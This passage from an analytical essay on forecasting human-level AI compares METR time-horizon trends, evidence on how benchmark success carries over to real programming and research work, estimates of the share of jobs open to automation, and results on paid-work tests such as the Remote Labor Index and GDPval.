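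Overall, the evidence supports a plain exponential at the faster pace seen since 2024. If the length of tasks AI can finish had doubled every four months from March 2025, it would have reached 22 hours in September 2026, closer to the reported 40 hours than METR's main trend came. METR had also tested alternatives in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. Progress may still be starting to accelerate beyond this pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably because AI was doing more of the research. That finding is based on an internal version of Epoch's index, not on time horizons. Cotra argues that if the effect compounds, human-level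 AI could come sooner than even the *AI 2027* team projected.

### How long is long enough?

Predicting a date for human-level AI also requires an endpoint, and Kwa and colleagues chose a task length of one month. They cite Richard Ngo's earlier proposal to measure general ability by the length of time over which AI systems outperform most human experts at most tasks. METR's horizon is much less demanding, since it requires success half the time on software tasks with automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues therefore claim only that a system with a one-month horizon could automate many software tasks that now take people a month.

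A second endpoint is AI that can do the work of AI researchers. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR expects agents to match human researchers on "challenging months-long research projects" in under a decade if recent trends hold. This matters because AI might then speed up its own development and compress years of progress into months. But METR's researchers do not equate a month-long horizon with automated research. In February 2026, when the trend already pointed to month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028, Thomas Kwa described a model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

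Nobody has evidence for a particular number of months. From a 40-hour horizon, the waits for different endpoints would be:

| Endpoint | Working hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Six months | 1,000 | 17 months | 33 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten years | 20,000 | 32 months | 63 months |

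Requiring AI to finish ten years of work instead of one month adds only about two years to the wait at the current pace. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about a year to every figure in the faster column, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. An employer might want 99% reliability, which a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach only on tasks of up to 24 minutes if β = 1. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a single faulty one could distort the result.

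Cotra doubts that the scale is still meaningful at these lengths. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and almost every project that takes years consists of smaller ones. She compares such a project to a school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each. If all long work were like this, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and assigning pieces to the rest. On that view, the scale needs to extend only to two weeks of work, one doubling beyond the figure reported in November, though at a higher reliability than 50%.

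She thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project in a way that a list of assignments can't convey, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work for long periods, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team, rather than one person working alone. A project that takes one programmer a year but ten programmers six weeks would then count as a six-week task.

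## Whether task length carries over to real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a way to check the result, which much ordinary work lacks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires success on METR's tasks to carry over to ordinary jobs. METR has tested whether it does, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing figures on how well AI handles their own researchers' work.

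### A trial with experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI sped up programmers in their normal work. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

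The jobs took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

This result can be reconciled with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about 50 minutes, which implies that the model could finish roughly three in ten two-hour tasks by itself. METR's human times are for newcomers. METR found a 5-fold to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers, so a task that takes these developers two hours might take 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. The model's chance of finishing a 10-hour task was under one in ten. The trial also measured people working with AI, who lose time writing instructions, waiting and checking the output even when the model fails.

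METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers would not take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR decided to redesign the experiment. AI probably did help programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but the trial cannot show by how much.

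### Passing the tests and finishing the job

METR also checked whether work that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. In August 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 jobs from projects in the first trial. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the code as a whole, none of it was ready to add to the projects as it stood. The model had written too few tests of its own, left out documentation or produced untidy code. Fixing a solution that passed the tests would have taken a person about 26 minutes, roughly a third of the time needed to do the job from scratch.

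A larger METR study in 2026 had four maintainers review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human-written code. On average, the AI's success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. The rate judged by maintainers also rose about ten points a year more slowly, though METR considered this result only suggestive. The AI couldn't revise its solutions in response to reviewers' comments, as a human contributor normally would, so the study probably understates how much of the work it could do.

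In the original time-horizon paper, METR had looked for a similar discount within its own tasks. It scored each of the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a mistake can be undone, whether conditions change during the task, and whether the agent has to coordinate with others. Each additional sign lowered success by about eight percentage points, but models improved at about the same pace on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This is the best early evidence that models reach a given success rate later on messy work but improve at a similar pace. However, even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average score was about 3 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

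### Other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons outside its own test suite, although it often had to guess how long the tasks would take people. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

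The length of task that AI can handle differs hugely between software and computer use but has grown at a similar rate in both, and scores on the OSWorld computer-use benchmark rose quickly after this was measured. In driving, the growth rate was different. A forecaster therefore can't apply the doubling time for software to nursing or management without separate evidence.

### Tasks delegated inside OpenAI

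The best evidence from ordinary work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November. It estimates how often AI agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them, without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed people on these tasks, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the time bands rest on estimated human effort. A September report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that for its earlier figures the company used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November report used the same method, its figures probably favour work that is easy to check,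 as benchmarks do. Fixing a broken program leaves a clear result, for example, but suggesting a research direction may not.

The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures seem to conflict with this claim because they count only tasks that agents finish without human direction, which the definition of an intern allows. Unaided success is closer to what METR's test measures.

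The trend is also hard to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices of task could both explain the improvement. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of a mix of these two kinds of task, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI did find that monitoring was among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

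Researchers may also have grown more ambitious, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Those users were outside the company, but the September report describes a similar shift towards longer tasks among OpenAI's own researchers. If people also began to delegate harder tasks within each time band, the agents improved by more than the success rates suggest. OpenAI's figures can't separate these effects, but rerunning the March tasks with the October agents would.

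OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. But such opinions are weak evidence about how much the agents speed up work, because the developers in METR's first trial were also confident that AI had helped.

### A horizon for real tasks

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. Placing each band at its geometric middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these estimates:

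| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon for October is a short extrapolation, because 46% is close to 50%. The 80% horizon is a much longer one, down to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the lower band. The curve in each column is also fitted to only two points, too few to test whether it has the right shape.

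The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at 80% success. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because testers choose tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier work people do in real jobs. He estimates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

Naam estimated the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes above, and about 9 minutes for tasks inside Google, where the model is Gemini 4 Argon. For the benchmark horizons, he used estimates that convert a model's score on Epoch's capability index into a METR-style horizon. These are between six and seven hours for the same models.

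The conversion is the most speculative step because it assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon in older models also holds for newer ones. METR's November 2026 update allows a partial check. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is usually a tenth to a fifth of the 50% horizon, so Astra's would be four to eight hours. The converted figure of six to seven hours falls within that range, so it is reasonable.

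Naam also gives a larger ratio that is harder to defend. A reconstruction of the best benchmark performance on 1 September puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. If the 50% horizon was about 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be two-thirds of it, when it is usually a fifth or less.

Google's own conclusions are consistent with a short task horizon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people were still involved in the parts that AI was beginning to automate. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google lists both of its warning levels for AI-driven machine-learning research as not reached.

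### Three objections to the gap

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that Epoch's index may not be the right measure to convert. This objection matters less now because METR has published newer horizons, which support a gap of about the same size without using the index.

Another possibility is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that their data understate what the best AI can do. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic reports the share of its research work that Claude leads, but this is not the same as the success rate on delegated tasks. Outsiders cannot easily get the missing data either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence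 could help other AI developers.

The few direct comparisons suggest that Anthropic's models have at most a modest lead over OpenAI's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards the organisation expects of people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. In Epoch's November results, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points. That is a real advantage, but it does not suggest a horizon 30 times as long.

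The most serious objection concerns impossible tasks. Some delegated tasks may fail however capable the agent is, because the request was unclear, the agent lacked access to a file, or the researcher's idea could not work. METR's tasks are at least meant to be solvable. A few impossible tasks can greatly reduce an 80% horizon, because they keep success below 100% even on very short work. The table shows how October's horizons change if a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks was impossible and only the rest count:

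| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, which seems high, a benchmark horizon of six to seven hours would still be about five times too long. Impossible tasks could explain much of Naam's gap but probably not all of it. Employers also may not care whether a task was impossible as given, because unclear requests and missing files are part of most jobs, and a good employee would notice the problem and ask.

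Part of the gap could also arise because OpenAI's classifier may estimate how long a task would take a researcher who already knows the code rather than a newcomer. If so, adjusting for the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold. The gap would still matter to a company deciding whether to give a task to an agent or an experienced employee, but it would reflect the value of knowing the job more than benchmarks being easier than real work.

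### Work that calls for judgement

OpenAI's figures and METR's older tasks both depend on whether someone can tell if the work succeeded. Developers have a similar problem with reinforcement learning, because a mathematical proof is easy to score but it may take a year to see whether a research direction was a good choice. Models could therefore improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on other tasks.

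Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of the second kind in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but that much more work was needed.

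These are only two tasks, and METR staff may have high standards for a test they would use. Still, designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so the result matters for any forecast in which AI takes over that work. The result can't be extrapolated, because a success rate of zero gives no growth rate and doesn't show how close the models came to succeeding.

### A constant discount or a widening gap

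If real work is harder than the benchmark by a constant factor, the discount makes the predicted dates later but doesn't change the rate of progress. A 33-fold discount is about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach any given length of real task about a year and a half after it reached the same length on METR's test. People who expect human-level AI soon could accept Naam's whole calculation and make their predicted dates only that much later.

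Naam thinks the delay between benchmark results and similar performance in real work is growing. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If he is right, the benchmark becomes a worse guide to real work as the horizons it measures get longer.

The rough horizons calculated above support both views, depending on the success rate. At 50%, the internal horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October. METR's longest benchmark horizon grew 3.3-fold over a similar seven-month period, from 12 hours to about 40. The benchmark horizon was about 14 times the internal one at the start and 18 times at the end, a small change given the uncertainty in all four numbers. At 80%, the internal horizon barely grew, while the benchmark horizon went from a little over one hour to perhaps six.

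The choice between the 50% and 80% figures has a large effect on forecasts. If the 50% figures keep rising at the same pace, in about two and a half years OpenAI's agents would have an even chance of finishing a month-long task. At the pace of the 80% figures, they would need about 14 years to do such a task with 80% reliability. But the 14-year forecast is extremely sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had done slightly worse on the longer tasks in October, finishing 33% of them instead of 35%, the fitted curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. The forecast would then fall from 14 years to less than six.

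The evidence for a large discount is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. METR's code reviews, the data from OpenAI and Google, and Epoch's trial of its own tasks all show AI doing worse on real work than benchmark scores suggest. The evidence that the discount is growing consists of Naam's comparison over four months, during which researchers were changing what they delegated, and METR's tentative finding that maintainers' approval rises more slowly than test scores. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from software and AI research, where agents have had the most training and results are easiest to check. The discount could be larger in other occupations, but nobody has measured it in most of them.

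## Estimates of the share of jobs open to automation

Most of the evidence on task length comes from software and AI research, which employ only a small part of the workforce. An economic measure starts from everything people are paid to do and asks how much of it machines could take over:

**distance = 1 − share of paid work that machines could do**

The endpoint of this measure is 100% of jobs, so forecasters don't have to derive one from the brain or from evolution. The current share is hard to estimate. Two well-known estimates for the United States, made a few years apart, were 47% and 9%.

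### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would pass by doing the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress toward that goal. The slides for his later lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) show 22 examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including computer programmer, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, he asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

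*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, ranked the employment test as more demanding than having a robot earn a university degree. The test is also closer than any exam to what most definitions of human-level AI require, but it needs a rule for counting jobs. If every job title has equal weight, automating geographers counts as much as automating retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Later researchers mostly solved this by weighting each occupation by its number of workers.

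*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Nilsson's test covers conspicuous, paid work but leaves out the unnoticed contributions that every job includes. For example, a receptionist who calms an anxious visitor does useful work that may not appear in any task list. If researchers rate only the listed tasks, they will overestimate how much of the job a machine could do.

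### Where the 47% came from

Nilsson proposed a measure but did not calculate it. Frey and Osborne produced the best-known estimate of this kind in *The Future of Employment* (2013), using expert judgement and machine learning.

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of a job's tasks, given enough data, and chose the occupations they felt surest about. They answered yes for 37, including accountants, cashiers and taxi drivers, and no for others such as surgeons, judges and waiters.
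2. They described each occupation by nine ratings from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. The ratings covered what they considered the main obstacles to automation: dexterity and cramped workspaces, creativity, and social skills such as persuasion.
3. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. An occupation scored highly if its nine ratings resembled those of jobs they had labelled "yes".

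Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers, or about 65 million people, were in high-risk occupations, those with a probability of automation above 70%. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations (30% to 70%) and 33% in low-risk ones (below 30%). Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

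They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the classifier would have done just as well if the labels had been consistently wrong.

Some of the labels look mistaken. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, pointed out that the official task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers and recommending changes to a company's operations, which few people in 2013 would have expected a machine to do. Frey and Osborne's theory treats manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but Coelli and Borland found that the model's high-risk occupations required more of it, on average, than the low-risk ones.

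The 47% figure also depends on how high a job's probability of automation must be to count as high risk. When Coelli and Borland lowered the cut-off from 70% to 50%, the share of workers at high risk rose to 64%, and when they raised it to 90%, the share fell to 31%. Any cut-off is arbitrary, so the figure is misleadingly precise even for someone who accepts every label.

### Counting tasks instead of whole jobs

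Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an international survey in which workers reported what they did, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a new probability of automation for each worker. They estimated that, on average, 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. A follow-up study also gave 9% for the United States.

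Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so the two studies do not disagree about technology, although many people took the 9% as a correction of the 47%. Coelli and Borland think most of the difference comes from the survey, which sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and asked about a limited set of tasks. Suppose a group contains two equally large occupations, one with a 95% chance of being automatable and the other with a 5% chance. If the occupations are rated separately, half of the workers are above the 70% threshold, but if the survey cannot distinguish them, every worker gets about 50% and nobody is above it. The general objection to rating whole occupations is sound, but the 9% may be as much an artefact of its method as the 47%.

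In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of the work in each occupation language models could speed up. They had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks, and counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. About 80% of American workers were in jobs where at least 10% of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in jobs where at least half were.

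Both figures measure exposure, which shows where AI could be useful, not the share of work that machines could do alone. If someone spends half their working time on exposed tasks and AI halves the time each task takes, that person saves a quarter of the working week. An employer might then need fewer people, but a person is still involved in every task. A job can therefore be fully exposed even if AI cannot do any of it unsupervised.

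*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a stricter test that is closer to Nilsson's. Raters split a task into parts and judge which parts AI could finish to an acceptable professional standard, weighting each by the time it takes. The work may need a quick human check but not substantial revision. If a model drafts a report in a minute and a person spends half the usual time rewriting it, the task counts as exposed under Eloundou's rubric but not as done under the stricter one.

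### What happened to the jobs at risk

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 scores with employment growth from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest. Over the full range of scores, employment in occupations rated certain to be automatable grew about 6.6 percentage points less than in those rated certain not to be. The scores therefore had some predictive value, but most of it disappeared once Coelli and Borland controlled for whether a job consisted of routine tasks, which economists already knew to matter.

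The think tank ITIF (2022) extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of only 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses. Employment of insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk ranking, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9%.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared the old scores with employment from 2019 to 2024. They also used a newer "AI applicability" score from a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant, which measures how widely and successfully people use AI for the activities in a job. A few of the occupations show how differently the two scores rank the same work:

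| Occupation | Automation risk (2013) | AI applicability (2024 data) | Employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.40 | −51% |
| Roofers | 90% | 0.01 | +5% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0.02 | −8% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.45 | +4% |

Frey and Osborne expected creative work to resist automation for decades, and their model gave manual jobs high scores despite the dexterity they require. Language models have since proved useful to writers and mathematicians but almost useless to roofers. Frey and Osborne's scores and the Copilot scores measure different things, since a Copilot user is still doing the job, but the contrast suggests that the experts of 2013 were wrong about which abilities machines would acquire first.

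On average, employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. This looks like modest support for the old scores, but Broady and colleagues could match only 70 occupations, all at the extremes of the Copilot ranking, and gave small occupations the same weight as large ones. Employment of fashion models, an occupation rated 98% likely to be automatable, grew by 131%. Without them, average employment in the high-risk occupations would have fallen by about 6%, the same as in the medium-risk ones.

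The newer score was no better at identifying declining jobs. Employment grew by 4% over the five years in the occupations with the highest AI applicability and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. Companies had not widely adopted generative AI for most of that period, so this is weak evidence about its eventual effects.

Frey and Osborne's reply to all of these comparisons is that they never predicted employment. They estimated what technology could replace and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They name cheap labour, regulation and public resistance among the things that could slow automation. Coelli and Borland accept this reply, so they tested only whether occupations at higher risk of automation grew more slowly than others.

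The reply is a good answer to anyone who read the 47% as a forecast of unemployment. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole paper, which also calls its probability scale a "rough timeline" and predicts that a first wave of automation will replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff. Two decades from the paper's publication end in 2033, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative employment will fall by only 3.9% between 2024 and 2034. According to Fortune (2023), Frey and Osborne revisited the paper after ten years and asked whether they had instead underestimated how soon automation would affect employment.

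### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect from generative AI is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

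The 19% is a relative figure. If employment of young people in the less exposed jobs had risen by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the more exposed ones. An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), found a relative decline of 16% after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace work rather than assist with it. It remained when the researchers left out technology companies, so a slump in the technology industry alone is an unlikely explanation.

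A general downturn would not explain the gap either, unless exposed jobs were more sensitive to it, because both groups being compared are young workers. Timing is another problem. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring in the United States, but researchers have not established how much of the gap it explains.

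### Why exposure has no date

Even an accurate exposure score isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because it measures exposure at one point in time and a forecast also needs a growth rate. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly declined to predict when language models would develop further or when companies would adopt them. Researchers could repeat the ratings every year, but a rise might reflect changes in raters' beliefs about AI as well as changes in AI itself. The rubric in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* rates tasks for successive stages of AI capability, but a forecaster would still have to estimate when each stage will arrive. To estimate when 20% and 100% automation would happen, Davidson had to tie them to amounts of effective compute.

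Employment data have dates, but they do not measure what software can do. Suppose new software halves the time an accountant needs for each client. If the number of clients stays the same, half of the work disappears, but if lower fees attract twice as many clients, all of the accountants keep their jobs with the same software.

Employment can also fall without any improvement in technology. The occupations where Copilot is least useful lost 9.5% of their jobs in 2020, during the pandemic and years before Copilot was available. More recently, some employers have cut jobs while spending heavily on AI. Broady and colleagues cite a report suggesting that, even where AI is not replacing technology workers, employers are spending the money that would have paid them on AI. The report came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. A forecaster who counted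 those job cuts as automation would overestimate what AI can do.

Steady employment does not show that AI cannot do the work. A company may keep its staff because the law requires a human signature, or because changing its procedures would cost more than it saved. Finding out what AI can do requires giving it the work and judging the result, as the Remote Labor Index does with paid freelance projects.

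## Counting the paid work AI actually completes

Since late 2025, several organisations have given AI systems work that people normally do for pay and counted how often the result was good enough. This is the economic measure in its most direct form:

**share completed = pieces of work AI finishes acceptably ÷ pieces of work attempted**

This share comes from finished work, unlike an exposure rating, which is a guess about what machines could do. It still depends on which work the test includes and who decides what is acceptable. In autumn 2025, the best results on two such tests were 2.5% and 47.6%.

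### Freelance projects

The lower figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each includes a brief, any files the freelancer needed, the finished work, its price and the hours it took. The 23 categories include architecture, animation, audio production, video games and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to about 29 hours and $630. The collection excludes jobs that need a team or repeated contact with the client.

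An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three judges decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. There is no partial credit, so an agent that produces nine good scenes of a ten-scene animation will probably score nothing for the project.

The best agent in October 2025 was Manus, from a start-up of the same name. It succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. These were mostly cheaper projects, so they accounted for only 1.2% of the available pay, $1,720 out of about $144,000. The most common failure was work below a professional standard, followed by incomplete work.

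Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% in the same table. If scores kept rising at their average pace since October 2025, about three points a month, AI would complete every project by mid-2028. But about half of the gain since then is the gap between Fable 5.2 and models only a couple of months older, so the pace depends heavily on a single release.

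100% may also be the wrong endpoint. If a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project and the judges only asked which version was better, the second freelancer would lose almost half the comparisons. The judges also consider whether a client would accept the work, and most competent work would pass that test, so a typical freelancer would probably score well above 50% but below 100%. Without a measured human score, the gap between 41.3% and human level is unknown.

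### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of professional work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The researchers favoured occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

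Each task involves producing work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judges whether the AI's is better, worse or about as good. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

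Two equally good experts would each win or tie a little more than half the time. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, each would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly below parity, and GPT-5.2 was above it unless ties were extremely common. On this test, AI reached the level of an experienced professional by the end of 2025.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Projects freelancers had completed | Tasks professionals wrote, based on their jobs |
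| Usual product | Designs, video, audio, 3D models, games, some documents | Documents, slides, spreadsheets |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Verdict | Would a client accept it as at least as good? | Is it better, worse or about as good? |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Later score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 83% (March 2026) |

GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so differences between the models tested do not explain the gap. Projects on the Remote Labor Index were about four times as long on average, which gave an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruined the whole job. Probably more important, many of them required the agent to judge things it could not perceive well, such as whether an animation moved smoothly or a room looked right from every angle. The few projects that agents did finish in 2025 were mainly in writing,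 audio, image generation and data gathering. Someone who had read about only one of the tests would have missed that AI was almost level with professionals on the kind of work in GDPval but had barely started on the kind in the Remote Labor Index.

Researchers also disagree about which work to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in areas where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. They point out that many jobs can't justify the price of the best models. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for tracking the best models but poor for measuring the distance to human-level AI, because most definitions of human-level AI cover most or all work, including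 government work.

### What an acceptable result saves

A model that does 39% of tasks acceptably does not save 39% of the time, because someone has to find out which 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving for GPT-5. An expert needed about 6.7 hours to do a task and 1.8 hours to review the model's attempt. Suppose the expert reviews every attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the attempt fails, 61% of the time:

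**1.8 + 0.61 × 6.7 = 5.9 hours**

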